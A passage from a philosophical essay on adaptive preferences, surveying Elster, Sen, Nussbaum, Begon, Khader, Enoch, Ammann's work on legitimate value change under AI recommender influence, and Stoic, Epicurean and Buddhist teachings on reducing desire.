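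A utilitarian can make room for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. But if preferences merely adapt to circumstances, he has no basis for choosing between the two lives, at least if he knows only how people rank their options. The preferences the labourer would form in the city would justify moving him there, but those he would then form back in the countryside would equally justify returning him. Elster doesn't think more experience is always better, though. Children who spent every second year in the countryside would choose between the two lives with better information, but he thinks they would have "less substance as persons".

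Precommitment means deliberately restricting one's own options, as when Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens. His preferences explain why he has few options, whereas the fox's lack of options explains his preferences. Some couples marry so that neither will leave on a whim. Others stay unmarried because they want to be sure their love isn't an adaptation to being stuck with each other. The two processes can also combine, since a couple who marry to protect their love may later love each other only because they are married.

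Elster's distinction between adaptation and manipulation matters most for the provider with the puzzle books. The political theorist Steven Lukes had argued that the supreme exercise of power is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he thinks the subjects adapt because they find frustration intolerable, not because their contentment benefits the rulers. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he even doubts that rulers can produce such attitudes on purpose. He writes that the oppressed may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression without having invented the oppression itself.

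The provider who spends 4 units to replace a desire for travel is a manipulator on this account, and Elster condemns manipulation outright. But the provider could instead cancel all the trips, spend nothing on changing anyone's mind, and wait for people to decide that travel is overrated. Their new preferences would be adaptive in Elster's sense, even though the provider had restricted their options to produce them. Elster's categories cover the restriction and the adaptation separately and don't settle how much blame the provider deserves for the new preferences.

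### Addiction and forbidden fruit

Addiction changes what people want, but it doesn't adjust their wants to what is available. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, but when Parfit's addict can't get the drug, her desire for it becomes painful.

Some people want things because they can't have them. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive, giving the example of someone who prefers London when in Paris and Paris when in London. Mongin objects that this person can always travel to the other city, so his wishes depend on where he is and not on what is possible for him. Mongin thinks a better counterpart to the fox in the sour grapes fable is the person who finds the grass greener on the other side of the fence.

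A taste for novelty can be ruinous. Elster illustrates this with an example adapted from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a person owns two goods and accepts any trade that gives him more of whichever he has less of. He starts with 1/2 of one good and 3/2 of the other, and then trades as follows:

(1/2, 3/2) → (3/4, 1/2) → (1/4, 3/4) → (3/8, 1/4)

He regards every trade as an improvement, yet his total holdings have fallen from 2 to 5/8. Curing him would make him better off and make his wants more his own. Elster finds adaptive preferences harder to deal with, because people who lose them may become less satisfied.

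### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's main example of this conflict is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes that it made people richer but raised their wants even faster. The numbers below are invented to fit his assumptions. They show how satisfied people would be in each kind of society, judged by their wants before industrialisation and by their wants afterwards.

| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society | Fairer industrial society |
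|---|---|---|---|
| By the earlier wants | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| By the later wants | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Industrialisation lowers people's satisfaction from 10 to 8, and they now know of something better that they don't have. They wouldn't want to go back, since the old life scores only 3 by their later wants. A utilitarian who uses only rankings can't say whether the change was good, because people preferred the old society before it and prefer the new one now. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to say that people should have stayed as they were.

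Elster thinks this is the wrong answer. People had started to form wants that weren't limited by their circumstances, and he thinks a large gain in autonomy can be worth some loss of satisfaction. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought the old way of life was cosy but "not worthy of human beings". Elster doesn't think more ambition is always better, and says that beyond some point the pursuit of material goods becomes an addiction.

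He also admits a gap in the argument. Some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could reasonably discount.

A bigger difficulty is that Elster can't say exactly what an autonomous want is, though he offers some signs that a want is not adaptive. One is that the person could do otherwise and knows it, so someone who worships while free not to probably isn't making the best of a necessity. Another is that the person still wants some things that are out of reach. More tentatively, he suggests that losing an option shouldn't completely reverse how someone ranks the others. In his example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than even a free civilian.

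Mongin points out that these signs conflict in Elster's main example. After industrialisation people wanted a fairer society, which suggests autonomy. But they had also reversed their ranking of the old society and the new one, which counts against it. Mongin is also uneasy about asking how people would have valued a kind of society they had never seen, as the 6 and the 7 in the table require. The simpler utilitarian comparison, 10 against 8, uses only people's views of the lives they actually led.

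The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had argued that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a ruler could make people free by conditioning them to want less. He concluded that freedom must depend largely on how many options people have. Elster agrees that such conditioning doesn't make people free, but thinks people can become freer by deliberately reshaping their own wants. This makes it essential to know how a want was formed, because someone measuring satisfaction may not be able to tell whether it comes from resignation.

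### Sen and the contented poor

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was less interested in how a want arose than in what others can learn about a person's life from their satisfaction. He wrote in 1985 that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may score highly for happiness or satisfied desires if they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Ingrid Robeyns, who quotes this remark in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, notes that Elster's notion refers only to a process, not to how well off someone is by any objective standard. Sen's worry would remain even if the person had become content through careful reflection, because they would still be hungry.

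Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health ran in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. By his account, nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Widows were generally among the most deprived people in Bengal, so Sen doubted that they were really so much healthier. He took their answers to show that people can come to accept deprivation as normal.

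In Elster's terms, though, a widow who doesn't realise she is ill has misjudged her situation, and she may want good health as much as anyone. The survey is therefore more direct evidence for Sen's distrust of self-reports than for adapted preferences. Alternatively, the widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to complain. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) point out in *Morbidity in India since 1944* that in Indian health surveys one household member may answer for another. If this happened in Singur, the figure for widows may partly reflect how attentive their relatives were.

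Sen made a similar argument in 2002 about whole populations. Kerala had the highest literacy and longest lives of any Indian state, and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools and medical care, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans when compared disease by disease. Sen argued that people with education and access to doctors are better at recognising treatable conditions.

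Comparisons between individuals have not generally supported this. A 2009 analysis of Indian national surveys, which Srinivasan and colleagues summarise, found that people with no education were about two and a half times as likely to report a recent illness as those who had studied beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that disadvantaged people reported more illness in data from 2014. But in a study within Kerala, people in the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report illness than those in the lowest-spending ones.

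The national results count against the view that deprivation usually makes people report less illness than their better-off neighbours. But they don't show that poor people report all their illness. If 30 out of 100 poor people are ill and half of them say so, while 10 out of 100 rich people are ill and all of them say so, the poor will report more illness than the rich, 15 cases to 10. Half of the illness among the poor will still go unreported. Finding out how much illness people leave out would require medical examinations of the same people.

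### The capability approach and Nussbaum's list

Sen proposed looking directly at people's lives instead. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* quotes a 1987 passage in which he called the living conditions a person can achieve "functionings" and the ability to achieve them "capabilities". Being well fed is a functioning. A fasting person and a starving person both lack it, but only the fasting person has the capability, since she could choose to eat. On this approach, governments should ask what people are able to do and be, and reported satisfaction doesn't make up for a missing capability.

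The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and drew up a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and play. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to treat some objects of desire as more important than others, and that some existing preferences are bad bases for policy. A government that simply gave people what they wanted would give less to women who had learned to want less. For example, a woman whose family never let girls attend school might say she has no use for reading, and a government that followed her preference would leave her unable to read.

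Nussbaum acknowledges that her list goes against what many women have wanted for themselves, as well as against traditions in which men denied these things to women. Her main answer to the charge of paternalism is that the goal is capability, so a woman who is able to do something on the list may still decide not to. She accepts that this doesn't remove the problem entirely, because choice, as she understands it, requires critical reflection, and many people live without much of it.

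According to Robeyns, Nussbaum counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the list and has been deformed by injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit. Someone can therefore turn down an item on the list for good reasons, but an outsider has to judge whether she has. Robeyns warns that outsiders can mistake a lack of options, or a sensible trade-off, for an adapted preference. She also cites the development researcher David Clark, who found only limited support for the claim that adaptation is widespread. Later writers, such as Serene Khader, have tried to state more exactly when adaptation is objectionable.

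Adaptation is also a problem for the capability approach. Robeyns notes that if a community votes on which capabilities matter, people with low aspirations may leave out the ones they have given up on. Nussbaum's list is less vulnerable because she defends it by argument instead of a vote. But people may also fail to use capabilities they have. Tania Burchardt found that among British sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed. If officials looked only at capabilities, they would treat those who left as having made a free choice.

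### What the three disagree about

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum would all object to a government that kept people poor and defended itself by saying they were content, but for different reasons. Elster objects that people's circumstances shape their wants without their consent. Sen objects to judging how well people are doing by their satisfaction, which can stay high while they go without food or medical care. Nussbaum's main objection is that people lack something everyone should be able to have, whether or not they now want it.

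These objections don't always apply to the same cases. A rich man who fails to get into an exclusive golf club and decides that golf is dull has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, but he has lost nothing on Nussbaum's list. A prisoner who trains himself to want only what his cell contains has planned his own character, so Elster would not call his preferences adaptive. Sen would still not take his contentment as evidence that he is living well, and Nussbaum would still say that he should be able to leave.

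## Telling objectionable adaptation from legitimate change

Circumstances shape almost everything people want, so the influence of circumstances alone can't make a preference suspect. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, points out that even the most privileged people have limited options and often come to value the ones they have. If every such preference cast doubt on a person's choices, other people could interfere with almost anything anyone did. Philosophers have therefore looked for a test to identify the objectionable cases.

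### Five cases

Suppose that all five of these people are content:

- A woman grew up in a village where no girl went to school. She is now thirty and can't read, and she has no wish to learn.
- A keen climber loses the use of her legs in an accident. Within a few years she has built a life around teaching and a choir, and she no longer wants her old life back.
- An accountant with no religion converts, joins a strict order, and stops wanting money or a partner.
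- A student finds a modern string quartet unbearable, keeps listening to it for a term, and comes to love it.
- A viewer used to watch all kinds of films. After a year with a video feed he wants only the crime clips it shows him most, though he can still search for anything.

Most people would probably worry about the woman who can't read, feel uneasy about the viewer, and accept the other three. These reactions could be mistaken, but a test that goes against one of them needs a good argument. The table applies four tests to the five cases. "Suspect" means there is reason not to take the preference at face value.

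| A preference is suspect if | No schooling | Disability | Convert | Difficult music | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the person doesn't know what caused it | Suspect | Often suspect | Depends on the convert | Acceptable | Suspect |
| the person wouldn't endorse it on reflection | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the viewer |
| it costs a basic part of a good life | Suspect | Disputed | Usually acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
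| the person had no acceptable alternative | Suspect | Disputed | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) distinguishes two ways a preference can be unreliable. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's interests, so that she would be better off wanting something else and getting it. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, has a preference that is only well-being adaptive, because nobody owes him grapes. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may have a preference that is only justice adaptive, because it fits what she cares about but doesn't justify giving her less food.

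The woman who can't read may likewise be right that lessons would do little for her at thirty, in a village with no work for literate women. But as Nussbaum argued, a government shouldn't base its school policy on preferences like hers.

### Causes the person doesn't notice

Elster's adaptive preferences form without the person's knowledge. Ben Colburn, a philosopher who defends Elster's view that this undermines autonomy, adds that the influence is covert, so the person can't be aware of it. The fox could hardly keep believing that grapes aren't worth having if he admitted that he believes it only because he can't reach them. The argument for using covert influence as the test is that people haven't really decided on a preference for themselves if they can't see where it came from.

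The student passes easily, because he chose to keep listening and knows why his taste changed. The convert passes if the arguments he cites really persuaded him, but perhaps not if he converted because he was lonely and the order was kind to him. The viewer fails if he thinks he simply discovered a liking for crime clips.

The climber may have lost interest in mountains without noticing, since nobody plans most of a recovery. On Elster's view, her new preferences would then be suspect even if her life is going very well. Nussbaum objects to Elster on similar grounds. As Begon reports, she points out that adults who once dreamed of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player have usually adjusted their hopes, and that this is often a good thing. Whether they noticed the adjustment makes little difference to whether it was good.

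The test can also be too lenient. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Natalie Stoljar recounts Nussbaum's case of Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad but something women have to put up with. She seems to have understood her situation quite well. Colburn's stricter condition makes the test even more lenient. The viewer could read a notice explaining that the feed had trained his tastes, believe it, and still want the clips. The influence would then have been unnoticed but not covert in Colburn's sense.

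### Endorsement on reflection

Donald Bruckner presumes that people's adaptive preferences are rational unless they disapprove of them on reflection. If the climber thinks about her new life and approves of what she now wants, her preferences are as good as anyone's. This answer is attractive because it's hard to see who could judge better. It also deals sensibly with the viewer. If he looks back on a year of crime clips with dismay, his preference is suspect by his own standards. If he is glad of it, perhaps nobody else needs to worry.

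Bruckner admits that it is hard to say how much reflection the test requires. People can reflect and still approve of contradictory preferences, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

The test fails worst for people who approve of their own subordination. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a "Deferential Wife" who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. She seems entirely at peace with this, so she passes the test. The woman who can't read also passes if she believes that reading is for men and is happy with that belief.

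Some philosophers accept such results. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious view of marriage may be acting autonomously, if that view is what she most deeply cares about, though Friedman considers her less autonomous than someone who rejects norms of subservience altogether. Uma Narayan sets a lower standard, requiring only that a normal adult be free of serious cognitive or emotional impairment and of literal coercion. All five people in the test cases meet this standard. It therefore can't explain why the woman who can't read seems worse placed than the student, though it may be a reasonable rule for deciding when the state can override somebody's choice, which is Narayan's main concern.

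### When reshaping produces the endorsement

Zinke's thorough reshaper, who changes people's meta-preferences before their wants, would pass the endorsement test, because people would then approve of everything he did.

Pettigrew describes how circumstances can shape both a person's desires and his approval of them without anyone planning it. A gay man grows up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality, and because relationships with men are closed to him, he comes to prefer relationships with women. The community also limits what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone with that preference, then to prefer being someone who prefers that, and so on. His attitudes agree at every level, so reflection would only confirm them. Philosophers make the same point with the example of a hypnotist who implants both a desire and wholehearted approval of it.

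One reply is to look at the history of the desire. John Christman's test is whether the person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected critically on how she came to have it, where alienation means judging it negatively or reacting to it with negative emotion. Most people who got a desire from a hypnotist would presumably be furious about it. But Paul Benson objects that some influences go too deep for this test to detect. He describes a successful college student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks and regularly feels bad about them. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so completely that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had been aware of it happening. Someone who reshapes people's desires could also make them approve of the method.

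Another reply is to judge a change by what the person would have thought of it beforehand. The advantage is that a reshaper can't alter an answer already given. The student wanted to know what other people heard in the quartet, so his earlier self would have been pleased. The people who wanted the trip would have refused to swap it for a puzzle book. But the climber would have been horrified to learn, before her accident, that she would one day not want to climb, and the accountant might have despised the convert he became. The woman who can't read has no earlier self to consult, because her first preferences came from her upbringing.

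It helps to ask whether the person's earlier self would have accepted the method of change, rather than the result. Before his conversion, the accountant might have said that he was willing to follow good arguments wherever they led, even if he disliked the idea of joining a religious order. That would make his conversion legitimate, but the test doesn't help with the case of the woman who can't read.

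One could also ask whether the person can still revise the preference. Serene Khader, who has written mainly about women in development programmes, treats a preference as a sign of bad adaptation if it would disappear once the person had better conditions or knew more. One could test this by offering the woman lessons and seeing what she wants after a few months. The Stanford entry describes education programmes about female genital cutting that work somewhat like this. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women elsewhere who shared their religion. Diana Meyers thinks these programmes increase women's autonomy by developing their introspection and imagination.

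Lessons shape people too, so a woman who loves reading after a year of school may just have got used to school, like Elster's farm labourer in the city. She would at least have tried life with and without school. A bigger problem is that someone may be able to revise a preference but never want to. The viewer, for example, can search for any film ever made, but he doesn't, because he wants crime clips.

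Each of these replies makes it harder to reshape a person's desires successfully, but someone with enough control over that person's upbringing or attention could still do it. A standard that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes would avoid the problem.

### Costs to a basic part of a good life

Nussbaum judges a preference by its content instead of its origin, using her list of central capabilities as the standard. In her view, a society deciding what to guarantee should disregard a habitual preference for going without something on the list, but count an equally habitual preference for having it.

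Nussbaum defends this with an example from SEWA, an Indian organisation for self-employed women, which made videos showing women their options. She argues that people see the videos as progress because they already value self-respect and economic independence. Nobody would call equally informative videos progress if they taught women to hide in the house all day.

But if only the content of preferences matters, it doesn't matter how they were changed. If a hypnotist secretly made every woman in the village long for school, their new preferences would be perfectly good by this test. A person could still object to the hypnotist, but not on the basis of the test. Begon also points out that Nussbaum's reasoning is circular. Nussbaum hopes to justify her list partly by the agreement of people whose preferences are reliable, but she treats their preferences as reliable only if they already value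 what is on the list.

A convert's change of desires usually counts as legitimate. A celibate monk can see why the opportunity for a sexual relationship matters and still give it up, so his choice doesn't challenge its place on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Begon finds a harder case in an asexual person who considers that opportunity unimportant and flourishes without it. Nussbaum would have to remove the item from her list or discount that person's view.

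Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum treats physical disability as the absence of a basic good, and so has to dismiss a disabled woman's preference for her life as it is. Barnes would distrust a preference only when it has an outside cause such as mistreatment. A kidnap victim's attachment to her captor has such a cause, but Barnes regards a disability as a fact about the person herself, like her sex or sexuality.

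Begon accepts that it would be insulting to dismiss disabled people's preferences in this way, but she denies that most disabled people lack the central capabilities. Blind and deaf people do use their senses, though not all five, and Barnes herself quotes a deafblind writer whose world is "built of touch-sensations". Deafness is disabling mainly because hearing people have organised schools and workplaces around themselves, but no change in society would remove chronic pain. The climber falls between these cases. She can't get about without a wheelchair, but she can with one if buildings are accessible, so whether she lacks a central capability depends partly on building design.

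Begon thinks it follows that if society removed every disadvantage of being deaf and a cure then became available, deaf people would have no claim of justice to it, any more than plain people have a claim to be beautiful. She admits that this may seem callous.

In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon also reports Barnes's broader warning that people who misapply the idea of adaptive preferences entrench their existing biases. Someone who assumes that a disabled life must be worse can treat every happy disabled person as another case of adaptation, and then nothing the climber says about her life could change his mind. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* recommends that doctors consider how a patient's outlook and surroundings shaped each other long before she reached the clinic, instead of judging her preference in isolation.

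Khader keeps the idea of basic flourishing but adds a condition about causes. In her sense, a preference is adaptive if it is incompatible with a person's basic welfare and results from oppression. An accident isn't oppression, so the climber's preferences don't count as adaptive, whatever one thinks about disability. Khader also holds that a woman can have adaptive preferences and still be autonomous, which makes the label less insulting.

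Like Robeyns, Khader is wary of outsiders' judgements. She warns them against mistaking difference for deprivation, since people may meet a basic need in a way that visitors don't recognise. Stoljar's entry cites Narayan's example of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women say plainly that this limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing it gives them. An outsider who noticed only the limits would think the women had overlooked them, when in fact they had weighed them against the benefits. Their limited education is still a loss, however, and Khader's warning is no reason to ignore it.

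### Whether acceptable alternatives were open

Begon proposes that a preference is reliable evidence about what people are entitled to only if the person had the central capabilities when forming it, whether or not they valued them. Someone who enters a religious order well informed, under no pressure and with other options can have a reliable preference for a life with few possessions. A woman in a patriarchal society may want equally little, but her preference is unreliable if she never had the chance of more. The proposal fits the expected judgments about the convert and the woman who can't read. It also avoids Nussbaum's circle, because people can reject an item on the list once they have had the opportunity it describes.

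Rosa Terlazzo's test is about autonomy instead of entitlement. It sets conditions on the options a person had, but not on which option the person ends up preferring. If the woman had been able to go to a good school, had thought about it seriously, and still wanted to stay at home, Terlazzo would count her preference as her own. Terlazzo hopes to criticise people's circumstances without declaring any way of life unacceptable. Susan Brison's view, as Stoljar describes it, makes options part of the definition of autonomy. However clearly a person thinks, she chooses autonomously only if she has a wide enough range of significant options at the time.

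The viewer is a hard case for all three versions. Every film he used to like is still a few clicks away, so nobody has closed off any alternative. One could count an alternative as open only if the person notices it and can seriously imagine choosing it. The viewer might then fail that test, but so would many people with settled tastes, including the convert after twenty years in his order.

In Begon's version, whether a preference is justice adaptive also depends on when the person lives, because she thinks the list of central capabilities changes with what people can reasonably expect. A sixteenth-century villager could be as hungry and ill as a twentieth-century one, and mind it as little, but only the later villager's preference would be justice adaptive. She finds this less strange given that the test concerns what people's contemporaries owe them rather than what would make them better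 off, since both villagers might be better off wanting and getting better health.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020), the philosopher David Enoch considers why a person lacked alternatives. He thinks choices based on a preference are not fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violate the person's rights shaped that preference, even if the person endorses it. This applies to the gay man in Pettigrew's example, but not to a teenager who wants to be a composer, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy, because nobody has wronged her. Enoch doesn't claim that only injustice can make a preference nonautonomous.

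Pettigrew doubts that injustice always makes the preferences it produces less a person's own. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his problems alone. The police intimidate him and his job is insecure. He can't fix this by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time, he comes to value working together so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression produced this preference by closing off the alternative, but the preference hardly seems less his own.

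In his other objection, Pettigrew describes a society that gives women roles caring for others and gives men roles that reward self-interest. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately selfish, and both get exactly the lives they want. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's test, whether they are adaptive in that way depends on whether the society is oppressive, so neither question can be answered first.

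Enoch could reply that rights don't depend on whether people are satisfied. A law barring women from every other job would wrong them even if none of them wanted one. This avoids the circularity, but someone then has to say which rights people have, much as Nussbaum had to draw up a list of capabilities. And a provider who violated no recognised right could still train people to want whatever he already had to offer.

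### Whether adaptation is the problem

Dale Dorsey, who came up with the example of the pilot Faith, argues that adaptive preferences are not a special moral category. On his view, no one has reason to discount a preference just because it is adaptive, and any fault in an adaptive preference is of a kind that other preferences can have too.

The tests lend him some support. People can be ignorant of the causes of preferences that have nothing to do with limited options, and can want things that are bad for them even after choosing from many options. Enoch, who does think the category is useful, shows that many apparent cases don't belong in it. The teenager who wanted to compose might always have ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third. If she still prefers philosophy to law, her preferences haven't adapted. Her preference is adaptive only if she would now choose philosophy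 even if she could be a great composer.

The woman who can't read may be in a similar position. She might love to read in a village where girls went to school, but not want to be the only woman who does, because the neighbours would shun her. That is an ordinary preference between two bad options. Or she may believe that reading damages the eyes, in which case the problem is a false belief. Her preference has adapted only if she would refuse an education that was free, safe and respectable. These possibilities call for different responses. Enoch warns that taking away someone's best available option, without changing the conditions that made it the best, adds insult to injury. He also thinks it will often be very hard to find out which description is true, and that trying to find out might be wrongfully intrusive.

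If Dorsey is right, the new desire for puzzle books is no worse for being easy to supply. People can still object to the reshaping on the grounds that the provider deceived them, took away a trip they would have had, or changed their minds without asking. A match between what people want and what is on offer is a good reason to check for faults like these, even though the match isn't itself a fault.

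### Legitimate change under the influence of AI

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how they change. She concludes that designers must make sure their systems don't cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

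Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. She uses it to describe how a change in values came about, which she separates from whether the new values are good. She gives three examples that all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, and spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he understands what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and drugs to change its members. Finley has no particular opinion about jazz, but a recommender system supplies a lot of videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

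Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends on how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time. He was also acting on an early inkling of something valuable, which the philosopher Agnes Callard regards as typical of people who aspire to new values. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods soon took away her control.

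She finds Finley's case mixed. Finley had no inkling to follow and watched the videos passively. The company's commercial interests probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's experience did, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But this is still far from what the cult did to Elsa. The viewer with the crime clips is a similar case to Finley, and calling his change partly legitimate seems fairer than a plain yes or no.

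The student is in Daniel's position. The climber didn't choose her accident, but she could direct much of what came after it. Childhood is harder for this account because the woman who can't read had almost no control over her upbringing, and a girl whose parents teach her to love school has almost none either. Ammann presents her proposal as provisional and says she wants to test it on parenting and education.

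Her standard also faces a version of the problem of manufactured endorsement, because being able to turn back is little use to someone who no longer wants to. A feed could keep the stop button visible but make people less inclined to press it. Ammann's worry about compulsive use partly covers this, since compulsion weakens people's ability to reflect on what they are watching. It wouldn't cover a feed that made viewers fond of crime clips but left them calm and reflective.

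The duty not to prevent legitimate change covers a case that the four tests in the table do not. Suppose the student had used a music service that played him only what he already enjoyed. It would have met his existing wants without changing them, and he would never have come to love the quartet. A provider can therefore avoid reshaping people and still deprive them of wants they would have been glad to acquire.

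Ammann's standard would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody would have directed the change in themselves. She accepts that the standard rules out some good changes, because she thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse ones.

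## Teaching people to want less: wisdom or manipulation

Stoics, Epicureans and Buddhists have taught people to want less for more than two thousand years. A pupil who chooses this training and can stop whenever she likes is directing the change in her own desires, so the change meets Ammann's standard for legitimacy. But anyone can teach the same lessons, including people who profit when others want less.

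### What the ancient teachers asked

In the *Enchiridion*, the Stoic Epictetus, a former slave, separates what is within our power (our opinions, aims, desires and aversions) from what is beyond it (our bodies, property, reputation and status). He asks pupils to stop wanting things beyond their power, because people who want them will often fail to get them and will put themselves at the mercy of others. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), by the philosopher Hugh Breakey, quotes a passage in which Epictetus says that whoever can give or withhold what a person wants is that person's master.

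People taught to want less can still be ambitious. As Breakey describes them, the Stoics worked hard but found their satisfaction in doing things well rather than in succeeding. A Stoic could stand for election and campaign hard, provided his aim was to campaign well, which he could achieve even if his opponent won.

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and says that some of the natural ones are also necessary for happiness, bodily comfort or life itself. A hungry person's desire for bread is necessary, while a taste for expensive food is at best natural. The yearning to live for ever seems to be groundless, and Epicurus tries to remove it by arguing that death can't hurt us, because we no longer exist when it comes. He asks pupils to examine their desires in this way and to get used to plain food. They needn't give up luxuries, which he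 thinks people enjoy most when they need them least. He thinks they should pursue a life free from pain and fear, and that nobody can live pleasantly without also being prudent, honourable and just.

Of these teachers, Epicurus comes closest to recommending wants that are easy to satisfy, since he holds that natural things are easy to get and only worthless ones are hard. He also judges ways of life by their results. He says in a maxim from the *Extant Remains* that if the pleasures of profligates removed people's fears and taught them the limits of desire, he would have no reason to blame them. By the same reasoning, he would have little reason to object to puzzle books that gave their readers peace of mind, no matter who had created the taste for them.

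The Buddha's first discourse, which appears in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The First Teachings*, lists not getting what one longs for as a kind of suffering and traces suffering to craving for sensual pleasures, continued existence, or an end to existence. Suffering stops when craving stops, and the way to stop craving is the eightfold path, which trains how pupils think, speak, act, earn a living and meditate. Translators differ over whether pupils have to give up "desire", as in Wisdom Library's *The Dawn of the Dhamma*, or "craving", as in other versions. "Craving" is narrower and makes better sense of the advice, because a pupil with no desires at all couldn't want to follow the path.

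Epictetus and the Buddha would both see little progress in the plan to replace trips with puzzle books. The ten people would still crave something, and they would now depend on the provider for it.

### Five ways to stop pursuing something

Breakey thinks that critics of adaptive preferences have treated several different psychological changes as one. He distinguishes five, illustrated in the table with a violinist who wants a place in a leading orchestra and has failed ten auditions.

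| Mechanism | What she comes to think | Does she still want the place? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | It is wrong to want this | Yes, but she refuses to act on it |
| Resignation | Nothing I do helps, or what I want doesn't matter | Yes, but she has given up |
| Hellenistic adaptation | Wanting this was making me unhappy | No |
| Sour grapes | Nobody should want to play in an orchestra | No |
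| Emotional besmirching | Orchestras disgust me, and I can only think of their faults | Yes, underneath the scorn |

Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which he names after the period when Stoicism and Epicureanism developed. It can be as deliberate as Elster's character planning or almost unconscious. The violinist only has to notice at some level that she is getting nowhere, be unhappy about it, and have no reason to expect improvement.

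Breakey thinks most of the standard complaints are really about the other four mechanisms. The fox in the fable adopts a belief about the grapes without evidence. Vasanti, the abused wife in Nussbaum's example, never came to prefer the abuse, so he treats her case as resignation. He suspects that Elster's own examples, with their overshooting and quick reversals, mostly involve besmirching.

A quick change back is weak evidence of besmirching, though, because Breakey also thinks it reasonable for people's desires to grow when their prospects improve. A violinist who had adapted sensibly might therefore accept a surprise offer as gladly as one who had spent years sneering at orchestras. To tell them apart, we would need to know how each had thought about orchestras before the offer.

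### Happiness, objective value and autonomy

Breakey's most basic argument for Hellenistic adaptation is that it makes people happier. Hopeless desires cause anxiety while people pursue them and disappointment when they fail. Some are unpleasant just to have, like an itch. Hopeless desires also use up time and effort that could go to more achievable ones. Once the violinist stops wanting the orchestra, she can enjoy teaching or chamber music without feeling that she has settled for less.

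A critic might reply that she has still given up something worthwhile. Breakey answers that human goods must be connected to what humans can do. Following Nussbaum, he gives the example of children who wish they could fly and are better off when they accept that they can't. Failure can also prompt people to think about which aims are worth the trouble. People don't adapt to everything, though. When nothing they do makes a difference, they become passive and unhappy, which suggests to Breakey that everyone needs some control over their life.

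Looking for the limits of adaptation may therefore reveal some basic needs, but it is likely to miss others. Reading may be a basic good even though the village woman who can't read has adapted to living without it.

Breakey also argues that this kind of adaptation can be autonomous. Elster accepted this for deliberate character planning, but people also shape their desires with much less effort when they burn an old lover's photographs or tell themselves to grow up. Since almost everyone wants to be happy, Breakey expects most people to endorse such changes on reflection, though someone who thoroughly reshaped other people's desires could produce that endorsement too. He makes an exception for adaptations based on mistakes. Epictetus described girls who saw that men valued them only for pleasure and so placed all their hopes in their looks. Breakey suggests that they may not have known of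 other ways to be happy, or how briefly this one would last.

Like Begon, Breakey thinks a preference can be good for the person who holds it and still be a bad basis for policy. Suppose a woman in a country that bars women from most jobs decides she doesn't want a career. If she turns down a job, others should respect her choice. But her preference is sensible because of her circumstances, so it gives nobody a reason to withhold jobs from her daughters, whose circumstances may be different. If she decides that careers are wrong for all women, her preference has changed from Hellenistic adaptation to sour grapes.

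Breakey also concludes that governments should keep laws and entitlements stable, because people can fit their desires to their prospects only if they know what those prospects are. A provider who promised everyone a trip and then cancelled it would frustrate desires he had encouraged.

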